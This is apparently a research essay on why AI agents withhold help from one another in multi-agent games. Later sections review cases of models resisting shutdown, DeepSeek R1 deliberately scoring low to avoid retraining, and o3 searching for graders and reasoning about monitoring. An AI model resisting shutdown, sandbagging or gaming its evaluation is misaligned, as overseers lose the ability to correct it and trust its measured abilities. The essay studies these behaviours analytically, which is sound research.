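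New runs could delete the notice about altered values or replace it with a statement that software checks every figure. If agents then sent more, that would be evidence that caution had held them back, as the predictions for a clearer instruction suggest. But the same change might also make agents more willing to ask and submit.

Developers could run a more direct test with the "helpful-only" versions they make to measure dangerous abilities, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. If a helpful-only version of o3 withheld as many figures as the ordinary one, refusal training probably wouldn't be the cause. Developers would need to check that the helpful-only version had lost its caution, because two late helpful-only versions of Opus 4.5 still refused often on one biology test, where earlier ones had refused less than 10% of the time.

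## Is competitiveness learned in reinforcement training the explanation?

A wish to stay ahead of the other agents would explain o3's bargaining better than caution does. A model might get such a wish from reinforcement learning. On this hypothesis, training rewards the model for its own success, the model learns to guard whatever gives it an advantage, and the habit carries over to settings where nobody is competing.

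Each link needs different evidence. The first needs training tasks in which a model does better by keeping something from others. The second needs the same model to guard its advantages more after reinforcement learning than before it. The third needs a model that withholds help even when it understands that it gains nothing by doing so.

### What the training rewards

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, suggest a source for the first link. Many benchmarks for reasoning models resemble board games or academic exams, where success means outperforming others. A model trained for such contests might acquire something like a zero-sum mindset, the belief that one party's gain is another's loss. Psychologists have linked this mindset to less cooperation in people. Li and Shirado offer this explanation as a conjecture and don't test it.

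The conjecture that models learn competitiveness in reinforcement training fits board games but fits exams poorly. A model that solves a mathematics problem in training gets a reward for matching the answer key, and it would get the same reward if every other model solved the problem too.

One common training method does compare attempts with each other. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, the model attempts a problem several times, and training adjusts it according to how each attempt did against the rest:

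advantage(*i*) = [*r*(*i*) − average *r*] / standard deviation of *r*

Here *r*(*i*) is the reward for attempt *i*. An attempt gets credit only for beating the average, as in a contest, but the attempts can't see or affect one another, and none can score higher by holding something back. Solving puzzles alone seems more likely to produce indifference than rivalry, since the tasks involve no one else to help or beat.

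### Reasoning models in social dilemmas

Most of the evidence for learned competitiveness comes from social dilemmas. Li and Shirado compared five reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same companies. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player can keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who receives double. In their public-goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them in a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. In the dictator game, the model decides how much of 100 points to give a partner who has none. The table shows how often the models cooperated in 100 trials and the average share they gave away as dictators.

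| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% | 50% → 10% |

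The effect is in the same direction throughout, but its size varies a great deal. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the first two games even without reasoning.

Reinforcement training can't be the whole cause of these differences. The Claude and Qwen3 comparisons each test the same model with its reasoning switched off and on. Li and Shirado also told GPT-4o, without retraining it, to reason in steps before it chose. With 15 steps, its cooperation in the public-goods game fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. Working through the payoffs was evidently enough to make GPT-4o defect more often.

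Contributing less made groups poorer. Over ten rounds of the public-goods game, four copies of GPT-4o earned a total of 3,932 points, and four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners in the early rounds by benefiting from their contributions, until the GPT-4o agents also contributed less.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a longer game with no stated goal. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and chose how much to put in that group's pot. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and shared among the group's members. One group also let members pay to reward or punish each other. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini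 contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions.

Within one model, o3-mini, contributions instead rose with the reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The last figure comes from a single run and may be due to chance, but these results don't support the idea that longer reasoning steadily makes a model more selfish.

By 2026, the difference between reasoning and ordinary models had nearly disappeared in one set of tests. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas, each played once. The five newer models nearly always defected, including a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had to answer without written reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train ordinary models on reasoning written by earlier models, which would make ordinary models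 poor controls for the effect of reasoning training.

But their prompt told each model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected was following its instructions. The models also cooperated much more when it was in their interest. When players could first agree on contracts that set payments based on each player's actions, they achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% without contracts. A fixed habit of treating others as rivals should have been harder to change.

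An older simulation, GovSim (2024), is evidence that cooperation doesn't generally decline as models become more capable. Groups of agents drew on a shared resource that would run out if they took too much. As Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues summarise it, the smaller models consistently exhausted the resource "despite good intentions". Stronger models did better, presumably because restraint there required foresight. GovSim predates o1 and its successors, so it can't show how reinforcement training for reasoning affects cooperation.

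### Selfishness, rivalry and indifference

Defecting pays in a social dilemma, so a model can arrive at it by arithmetic. Suppose an agent values each of its own points at 1 and each of everybody else's at *w*. A competitive agent has a negative *w*, an indifferent agent has a *w* of zero, and an agent that wants to maximise the group's total has a *w* of 1. In a public-goods game with *n* players and a multiplier of *k*, putting in one point costs the giver 1 − *k*/*n* and brings *k*/*n* to each of the others. Contributing is therefore worthwhile when

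*w* × (*n* − 1) × *k*/*n* > 1 − *k*/*n*

In Li and Shirado's game, with four players and a multiplier of 2, *w* has to be above 0.33. In the game used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, it has to be above 0.56 if all seven agents share a pot and nobody rewards or punishes anyone. Both figures treat each round as the only one. An agent that defects could therefore be mildly kind, indifferent or hostile.

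In the sharing experiment, an agent loses nothing by sending a figure, so any *w* above zero is enough for it to share. An agent with a *w* of 0.2 would keep everything in a dilemma but answer every request for a figure. DeepSeek-R1 comes close to this pattern. It never cooperated in 200 trials of Li and Shirado's first two games, but it answered every request in the ten-round version of the sharing experiment. The sharing experiment's instruction to cooperate may account for some of this contrast, since the dilemmas had no such instruction.

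Li and Shirado's punishment games come closer to separating selfishness from rivalry. In one, the model has given a partner 50 points and received nothing back, and it can then pay to destroy 30 of the partner's points. A selfish agent never pays. An agent that wants to finish ahead pays whenever the partner loses more than it does. If reasoning training made models competitive, reasoning models should punish more. All five punished less:

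- o1 punished in 4% of trials and GPT-4o in 13%;
- Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 74% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 100%;
- R1 in 79% and DeepSeek-V3 in 90%;
- Claude in 74% with thinking and 92% without;
- Qwen3 in 57% with thinking and 96% without.

Results were mixed in a second game, in which the model states the lowest offer it would accept from a partner dividing 100 points. Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so a competitive model should demand more. R1 and Claude demanded more when reasoning, but the other three reasoning models demanded less.

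The results of the longer game also fit selfishness better than competitiveness. A token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target, and a token spent on a reward gave the recipient one. An agent that cared about its rank would have no direct reason to buy rewards, yet every reasoning model bought more rewards than punishments. Human players in the experiment that inspired the game bought more punishments than rewards.

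Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the models' reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. Competitiveness almost never appeared, while maximising one's own payoff was among the most common. Stated reasons can mislead, as the experiments with planted hints showed, but here they agree with the models' decisions about punishment.

### Does the hypothesis fit free sharing?

The reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro shared almost everything, as did o3-mini in the ordinary game. Reinforcement training for reasoning is therefore not enough to make a model withhold free help.

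A narrower hypothesis is that something particular to o3's training made it competitive. This is possible but hard to test from outside, because OpenAI hasn't published the training tasks it used, and nearly any difference between o3 and the other models would fit the hypothesis. The sharing experiment doesn't strongly favour it either. If o3 were competitive, hiding everyone's revenues should have made it behave less competitively, but this helped little if at all.

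Trading is also strange behavior for a rival, because a swap helps the other party, and in this game it may help the other party more. Yadav and colleagues print a note in which GPT-5-mini proposes a trade because a "direct swap meets both our needs". Even Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have considered exchange, as it wrote that it was answering colleagues' requests first "to build goodwill". Both models described sharing as part of a continuing relationship. In practice, Gemini gave first, while o3 planned to wait until it had received something.

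### Habits of negotiation

A model could have learned to bargain without reinforcement training. The text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, includes many negotiations, in business correspondence, fiction and guides to getting a good price. A model trained to continue such text might well respond to the sharing experiment's businesslike prompt with an offer.

This account explains why the agents bargained in stock phrases, as when agent 4 asked what agent 7 could offer in exchange. It also explains why agents would trade without any sign of hostility. It doesn't explain why o3 bargained so much more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were presumably first trained on much the same kind of text. Later training must have strengthened the habit in some models or weakened it in others, and the sharing experiment doesn't show which.

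If bargaining comes from pretraining, a version of the model with no reinforcement training should already bargain when given the same prompt, but if it comes from reinforcement training, that version should bargain less than later ones.

### Trade talk that spreads

Agents might also bargain more as a game goes on, because they keep rereading earlier offers. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how past rounds affect cooperation in repeated dilemmas. Copies of seven models played four games for up to 500 rounds and saw between 0 and 80 of the previous rounds. They were prompted to aim for long-term rewards and told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another.

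Seeing more history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of its choices in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two rounds of history and 20.6% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

The content of the history mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. As the history grew, words about trust and cooperation became rarer in the models' reasoning, but words about betrayal and risk stayed about as frequent, which doesn't suggest growing hostility.

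Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its choice, but 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons writes more about past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. They picked the game with the largest effect for each model, so this result is not typical.

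A model with a long memory can also leave a more forgiving partner worse off. When a Llama 4 Scout agent that saw two rounds of history played a trust game with one that saw 80, the agent with the longer history cooperated 28 percentage points less often. In three-player groups, replacing short-memory agents with long-memory ones reduced everyone's welfare.

Something similar could happen in the sharing experiment, where an offer to trade stays in the prompts of the agents who made and received it. If so, agents should withhold more in longer games. The appendix to Yadav and colleagues' paper gives response rates for three lengths, counted differently from the rates in the main results:

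| Model | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97.5% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 66.5% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 55.4% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.0% | 84.6% | 72.4% |
| o3-mini | 87.0% | 70.5% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.4% | 48.2% | 37.4% |
| o3 | 52.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.9% | 15.8% | 16.0% |

All eight models answered a smaller share of requests over 30 rounds than over 10, but o3's share barely fell, staying at about half at every length. Whatever stopped o3 from sending was therefore probably present from early in the game, as a disposition or a misreading of the prompt would be. In GPT-5-mini and R1, it seems to have developed during the game. Those two models also finished more tasks when their agents could no longer reread their own notes, although that change also hid the revenues.

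The decline may have causes other than trade talk. As figures spread through a team, more agents have each one, and an agent can ignore a request that another has already met. This probably explains some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline, since it finished a larger share of the possible tasks in the longest game. Longer prompts also make requests easier to overlook.

In a dilemma, past defections also give an agent a reason not to cooperate, because the partner may well defect again and cooperating would then lower the agent's own payoff. In the sharing experiment, an agent loses nothing by answering a colleague who once refused to help, so past refusals would have to affect it through imitation or resentment. Researchers could check this by borrowing the method of replacing rounds. They could rewrite the message history so that colleagues had always answered without conditions, keep it the same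 length, and see whether agent 5 then sends the figure.

### Before and after training

Testing the second link in the chain requires comparing versions of one model. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), led by the same researcher as *The Memory Curse*, compared three released versions of each of seven small open models. The first had only learned to predict text. The second had also learned from example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The third had been trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds.

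With up to 40 past rounds visible, both later versions cooperated less on average than the first in all six games that offered a choice between cooperating and not. Most of the drop appeared after supervised fine-tuning. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation was about 54% in the first version, 14% in the second and 10% in the third. Most of the effect of seeing more history also appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Seeing 40 rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the first version, 8 in the second and 11 in the third, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. If supervised fine-tuning causes most of the change, reinforcement learning can't be its main source.

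Only three of the seven models had reinforcement learning in their last stage of training; the other four learned directly from preferred and rejected answers. The table shows the three reinforcement-trained models separately, with the cooperation rates averaged across the payoffs tested. In the common-pool game, players choose whether to take a little or a lot from a shared resource.

| Model and game | Text prediction only | After example answers | After reinforcement learning |
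|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, public goods | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| DeepSeekMath, common pool | 91% | 59% | 22% |
| Nemotron-Cascade, public goods | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| Nemotron-Cascade, common pool | 26% | 36% | 23% |
| InternLM2, public goods | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| InternLM2, common pool | 44% | 26% | 38% |

DeepSeekMath best supports the hypothesis. Its cooperation fell sharply in both games after DeepSeek trained it on mathematics. It contributed about as rarely when contributing cost a fifth of its endowment as when it cost three fifths, which suggests a fixed habit more than careful weighing. But InternLM2 became more cooperative after reinforcement learning. Nemotron-Cascade became less cooperative, then a later round of reinforcement learning aimed at following instructions raised its average cooperation again. Reinforcement learning can evidently raise or lower cooperation, and what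 it rewards probably matters more than the method.

The first versions are also a doubtful baseline. Three of the seven contributed about 99% of the time in the public-goods game regardless of the payoffs. A text predictor could do that by repeating the first option or copying earlier rounds, without caring about the group. When Liu and colleagues halved each player's return on a contribution, average cooperation fell by about 3 points in the first versions and about 10 in the later ones. The later versions may therefore seem less kind partly because they understand the game better.

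Cooperation fell much less in the assurance game, the game most like free sharing. Players choose between a joint project and a safe payment, and joining pays more if enough others join. Joining still carries a risk that sending a free figure doesn't. Average cooperation was about 87% in the first versions of the models, 76% after supervised fine-tuning and 78% after the last stage of training. Training reduced cooperation most in games where defecting paid, as it would if models were learning to follow incentives.

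### Can a social habit transfer?

The third link is the assumption that a habit learned in one setting appears in others. An experiment in *The Memory Curse* makes this plausible, although the habit was cooperative. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, only on reasoning from the public-goods game. They selected passages that considered long-term consequences, regardless of the final choice, but 98% ended in cooperation.

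With 80 rounds of history visible, cooperation in the public-goods game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. It also rose in three games that were not in the training data: from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma, where players gain by undercutting each other's claims. The gains in the traveler's dilemma were unstable, because some runs with other history lengths collapsed into undercutting.

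The model may have learned to think ahead, or just to prefer whichever option the game presents as cooperative. Either way, training on one game changed its behaviour in games with different rules and labels. The effects of training on contests could plausibly spread in the same way. But all four games are dilemmas, and none shows whether a habit learned where defecting benefits the model would persist where defecting gains it nothing.

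A direct test would be to train three copies of one model: one on zero-sum games against other agents, one on games with a shared score, and one on puzzles it solves alone. All three would then play the sharing game. If only the first copy withheld figures, competitive training would be the likely cause. If the puzzle copy also withheld them, indifference would be a better explanation, because its training would not have taught it to protect an advantage over others.

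Some newer models help other agents without being asked. Copies of GPT-6 Astra, for example, posted their findings on Eichhorn and colleagues' message board. A model with a strong competition prior would have kept those findings to itself, or at least waited for the others to post first. OpenAI trained both Astra and o3, so the bargaining was not a lasting feature of its training.

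## Is a misreading of the task the explanation?

Agent 5 could have wanted to help and still failed to because of any of four errors. It may not have realised that agent 4 needed the figure. It may have thought its instructions called for a trade, or that sending the figure would lower its own payoff. Or it may have meant to answer and then lost track of the request. Clearer wording could correct a misunderstanding of the instructions or payoffs, but it would probably do little if the agent had forgotten the request.

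### Not seeing what others lack

The best evidence about unnoticed needs comes from hidden-profile tasks, where a group must pool its facts to choose correctly. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and tested 15 models. In one task, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a nearby hill, which makes the hill look like a poor choice. The road to the city crosses a river by a bridge, and only one leader knows that a dam is about to release water into that river.

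A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, but when the facts were split among several agents, accuracy after discussion was 30.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that agents don't consider what others might know but haven't said, so they settle early on the option that the shared facts support. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%. Its agents pointed out new facts and asked for more, while weaker models' agents simply agreed with each other.

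Three changes to the discussion help to locate the failure. The table gives accuracy on 18 of the tasks.

| Version | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent restates all disclosed facts each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents must exchange facts and doubts before deciding | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Software discloses every fact at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

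The agents reasoned well once they had the facts. They also readily disclosed facts when the procedure required it, even though nobody told them that others held different facts. That makes unwillingness an unlikely cause of their failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better when the disclosed facts were repeated, so some of its failures may have come from losing track of what others had said.

A simple instruction to share helped less. On three tasks, GPT-4.1's groups chose correctly 23.3% of the time in the ordinary version, 36.7% when told that agents held different information, and 46.7% when told to share everything. A single agent with all the facts was correct 73.3% of the time. The standard prompt called for replies of one or two sentences, which may have limited even agents that were trying to share everything.

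People make the same mistake. Li and colleagues put 96 people into groups of four and paid them for a correct answer, with a bonus if the whole group got it right. People given all the facts chose correctly 60.4% of the time before any discussion. Those who had to pool the facts chose correctly only 38.5% of the time after a 15-minute chat, although withholding facts could only cost them money.

In most of these omissions, nobody had asked for the missing fact and the agents couldn't tell that others lacked it, so they don't count as gratuitous non-helpfulness. Agent 5, by contrast, had received three requests. In the sharing experiment, every task lists the figures it needs and the directory lists who holds them, so an agent is unlikely to miss what it should ask for. HiddenBench is better evidence about why agents rarely volunteer information than about why they ignore requests.

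### Willing partners who misunderstand each other

Agents can also share freely and still fail. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a pair a copy of the same maze with about half the squares hidden. The hidden squares differed, so together the two copies showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could describe the maze however they liked. For comparison, a single agent worked with both copies.

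Almost all of the 32 models did worse in pairs than alone, even though each was working with a copy of itself. In one conversation between two Grok 3 agents, the first gave positions as row then column without saying so, and the second read them as column then row. The start and the goal lay on the diagonal, where both orders give the same coordinates, so neither agent noticed the mismatch. They agreed to avoid an open square and step into a wall. The first agent had also described hidden squares as open.

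Much of the gap closed when a stronger model wrote the opening turns before a weaker one took over. An early misunderstanding evidently does lasting damage, and a good start can prevent it. This kind of confusion is less likely in the sharing experiment, because every figure has a fixed name and a listed holder.

Davidson and colleagues appear to list the models in the maze experiment from best to worst, and if so, o3 comes second and GPT-5-mini third. Yet both models ignored many requests in the sharing experiment. Agents in the maze have no separate earnings and nothing to trade, so the ignored requests may come more from features of the sharing game, such as its prices and rankings, than from a general inability to work with a partner.

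### What taxonomies of failure count

*ToMAS* (2026) describes a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure drawn from 1,642 records of failed teams. It traces most failures to how the system was specified and coordinated, and fewer to weaknesses in the underlying models. One group, "inter-agent misalignment", covers agents that don't correctly track, interpret or respond to what others know or intend, so it includes both agents that misunderstand a colleague and agents that ignore one.

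*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* applied the same taxonomy's label for withheld information to conversations among three small models. Training agents to disclose more facts barely changed how often the label applied. This can happen because GPT-5-mini judges each conversation as a whole, so an agent that shares nine facts but withholds the tenth can still receive the label. Training did make agents less likely to ignore teammates' input or to continue without asking for clarification.

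Of the 3,211 failed discussions that Pitre and colleagues collected, 351 involve misreading the question and only 29, or 0.9%, involve poor information sharing. Another 300 have a label that doesn't distinguish between ignoring evidence and not passing it on. The low figure for poor sharing is weak evidence that agents share willingly, because few of them had a private fact to withhold. Most were debating the same exam question, and from the second round they could see each other's answers and explanations.

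The collection has more evidence on how misreadings persist. Groups often corrected an agent that had misread the question, but they had much more trouble correcting a wrong framing, a mistaken view of what kind of problem they faced. In a comparison of similar debates, 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes had agents who kept a wrong framing after somebody had offered a correction. Teams of copies of one model seemed to recover less often than mixed teams, perhaps because the copies shared blind spots, but the two kinds of team also faced different questions.

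All ten agents in the sharing experiment are copies of the same model, so if one mistakes the game for a market, the others probably will too. Each offer to trade then makes that reading seem correct.

### The shutdown dispute

The best-known argument over a misread instruction concerns models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported these cases. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises the group's fullest study, by Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they received a warning that running it again would shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

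Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. In 2025 they rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's, because they counted anything other than immediately running the command as a failure to comply.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
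|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown comes before every other instruction, and to keep running the command | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

Gemini's reasoning supported the suspicion that it had misread the task. When it was told to allow a shutdown but did something else, it wrote about finishing its main task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning also expressed doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The wording that made Gemini comply fully also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini across 500 runs.

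Palisade had tried clearer wordings on more models, with less success. According to Thorstad, a plain instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

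In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test, Palisade's wordings worked less well than their own, perhaps partly because theirs also explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes done nothing when ordered to shut down, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept the order.

The two sides now agree on more than their argument suggests. A Palisade researcher has written that both sides attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade never claimed the models wanted to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that their results do not rule out a mild preference for survival, and that their wording would not prevent every similar failure. They also consider the behaviour a real concern, because an agent that misjudges its instructions can do harm without meaning to.

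Commentators still disagree about how much we learn when a change of prompt removes the behaviour. The Palisade researcher argues that somebody can always find a prompt that removes a given behaviour, so finding one explains little. Critics on the forum LessWrong add that a model resisting shutdown to finish its mathematics is already following the reasoning they fear, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Nanda replied that a goal taken from the prompt is much easier to control than one the model carries from task to task. Thorstad points out that most of the persistent resistance comes from a single model, in a single task where resisting harmed nobody.

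### A test that DeepSeek R1 tried to fail

DeepSeek R1's underperformance on a mathematics test led to a closer argument about what it proves when a change stops the behavior. In *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya describe how they traced the cause. The prompt said that the researchers wanted to determine whether the model could be deployed. A document in the test's files said that a model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would be trained to forget the subject. R1 could have answered nearly every question, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs.

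R1 often inferred from the two statements that the researchers must want a low score, because they wanted to deploy it and high scorers would not be deployed. This inference is poor, but it concerns what the user wants, not R1's own survival.

Gerson and Aditya tried to correct the inference without asking for a high score. In one version they removed the sentence about deployment, made the document longer, and marked the passage on consequences as a note for developers that models should ignore. Underperformance fell to 6.5%. Another version kept the first two changes but moved the passage into a log of past edits, according to which the developers had removed the policy from the model's instructions but it still applied. That cut the rate to 4.2%, and in o3 from 31.6% to zero. By contrast, asking in one sentence for an accurate picture of R1's maximum ability left the rate at 34.9%.

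The investigators first concluded that confusion fully explained the behaviour of both models. Bronson Schoen, who had worked on earlier tests of o3, objected that in those tests o3 underperformed when high scores threatened its deployment or abilities, but not when they had unrelated consequences. The investigators replied that the prompt's mention of deployment might explain the difference, since only the threats to deployment or abilities conflicted with that mention. Schoen then produced results from prompts that didn't mention deployment. In many of them, o3 still underperformed when its deployment or abilities were at stake, but didn't underperform significantly otherwise.

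The investigators accepted that these results answered their objection and withdrew their strong conclusion about o3, but they stood by it for R1. Schoen claimed only that at least some of o3's underperformance came from wanting to avoid the consequences, which could be true even if most of it came from confusion. The two sets of tests also used different documents, so o3 could have been confused in one set and trying to avoid the consequences in the other.

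### What a cure by clearer wording proves

A clearer instruction can remove a misunderstanding, but it can also outweigh a motive. Suppose an agent obeys an instruction when

*c* × *w* > *k*

Suppose an agent obeys an instruction when *cw* > *k*, where *c* is its confidence that the instruction applies, *w* is the weight it gives to obeying, and *k* is the pull of whatever it would otherwise do. If *w* is 10 and clearer wording raises *c* from 0.4 to 0.95, then *cw* rises from 4 to 9.5. An agent with a pull of 3 obeys either way, and one with a pull of 12 disobeys either way. An agent with a pull of 6 disobeys the vague instruction and obeys the clear one. When clearer wording makes an agent obey, this shows that its pull lies between 4 and 9.5, but not where the pull comes from, which could be another instruction, such as finishing the mathematics, or a disposition.

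If a clearer instruction stops the behaviour, that puts an upper limit on the strength of any disposition behind it, given how much weight the agent puts on obeying. Whatever made o3 resist shutdown was too weak to override a plain order, while Grok 4's resistance persisted under several. A gradual improvement as the wording gets firmer doesn't show whether the agent was confused or reluctant, because it would improve in both cases.

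A clarification that orders the agent to do what it has been leaving undone is the least informative kind, because the order also counteracts any motive for not doing it. The protocol that doubled GPT-5-mini's output included such an order, so the increase doesn't rule out a weak unwillingness. Correcting the agent's belief without changing its orders is a better test. Gerson and Aditya came close to this with the log of past edits, which kept the threatened consequences in force but made them less prominent, so a model with a weak wish to avoid them might have overlooked them.

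Rajamanoharan and Nanda's last version went further and removed the competing task. Once the problems were finished, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all accepted the shutdown every time. A strong wish to survive would still have given them a reason to resist. The equivalent test for agent 5 would give it figures but no tasks of its own. If it then answered every request, its own tasks had been keeping it from helping, either by taking up its attention or by giving it a reason to hoard figures.

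A model can also misread a task in a way that suits it. Schoen warns that models often reason that the user wanted whatever the models were inclined to do, and that investigators who readily accept confusion as an excuse will miss real motives. Investigators can check for this by keeping the wording fixed and changing only what the model stands to gain, as Schoen's tests did. If the model really misread the words, it should still misread them when the gain is removed.

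### Why a model might read too much into a prompt

Both cases fit the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to treat any surprising material in a task as a hint. Gemini may have taken the shutdown message for a puzzle, as R1 took the document for an instruction, because such guesses had usually been rewarded in training.

No published experiment tests this account directly, but o3's training provides related evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI compared versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Later versions reasoned more about how a task might be graded or monitored, and searched the files for a grader more often. In one test, reasoning about grading or monitoring kept increasing while the total amount of reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning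 doesn't explain the trend.

The habit is more selective than using every available detail. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* considers whether models exploit a hint simply because it is there. The model in its tests exploited a hint about "reward" and, as training went on, increasingly exploited "score" and "grade" too. It did not exploit the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss", so it seems to have learned to look for what counts as success.

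### What could agent 5 have misread?

A model searching for what counts as success could easily mistake its own line on the Revenue Board for the real goal, because the board looks like a score. It would then act like a rival because it misread the instruction, even if it had no general disposition to compete. But hiding the board had little effect on o3, so this can't be the whole explanation unless o3 had already inferred the same goal from the rest of the prompt.

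The word "transfer" could make an agent misjudge the payoffs, but on its own this is a weaker explanation than it first seems. Suppose agent 5 thought that sending a figure meant losing it. Each task needs four of the 100 figures, so the chance that either of its two open tasks needs a particular figure is

1 − 0.96² ≈ 8%

In the other 92% of cases, agent 4 has an immediate use for the figure and agent 5 does not. To maximise the group's revenue, agent 5 should therefore send it, and ask for it back if a later task requires it.

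The same mistake matters more to an agent that cares only about its own earnings. Under the real rules, that agent loses nothing by sending, but under the imagined ones it gives up something it has a 56% chance of needing for at least one of its next 20 tasks. A false belief about transfers could therefore make an indifferent agent withhold consistently, and correcting the belief would stop the withholding without making the agent care about anyone.

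Existing records could help show whether agents mistake the numbers attached to the figures for prices. An agent that does should withhold a figure marked 100 more often than one marked 15, whereas an agent that has only misunderstood transfers should withhold both equally often. Yadav and colleagues publish response rates by model, not by the number on the figure, but their logs should contain the data for this comparison.

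All eight models read nearly the same prompt, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost every request, so misreading can explain o3's different behavior only if o3 was more likely to misread. That is plausible, because R1 underperformed far more than other open models that saw the same document, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 reacted very differently to the same shutdown instruction. But this doesn't explain why o3 in particular would mistake a cooperative game for a market. That explanation would have to come from its training.

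Other results suggest that GPT-5-mini has a broader difficulty with coordination. On three HiddenBench tasks, groups of its agents never chose correctly unless Li and colleagues prompted at least one agent to dissent. Those tasks have no prices, rankings or transfers to misread. But GPT-5-mini apparently did well in the mazes, where the agents knew that half the map was missing and had to ask about it.

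An agent that misreads fixed rules should do so from the first round. This fits o3's behavior, but GPT-5-mini and R1 ignored requests only in the longer games, so they may instead have lost track of requests as the history grew.

Researchers could test whether an agent ignored a request because it lost track of it. They would replay the turn with the same wording, but with the request moved from the middle of the history to the end. An agent that had lost track of it should now send the requested figure, while one that thought sending the figure would put it at a disadvantage, or that wanted something in return, would have no new reason to send it.
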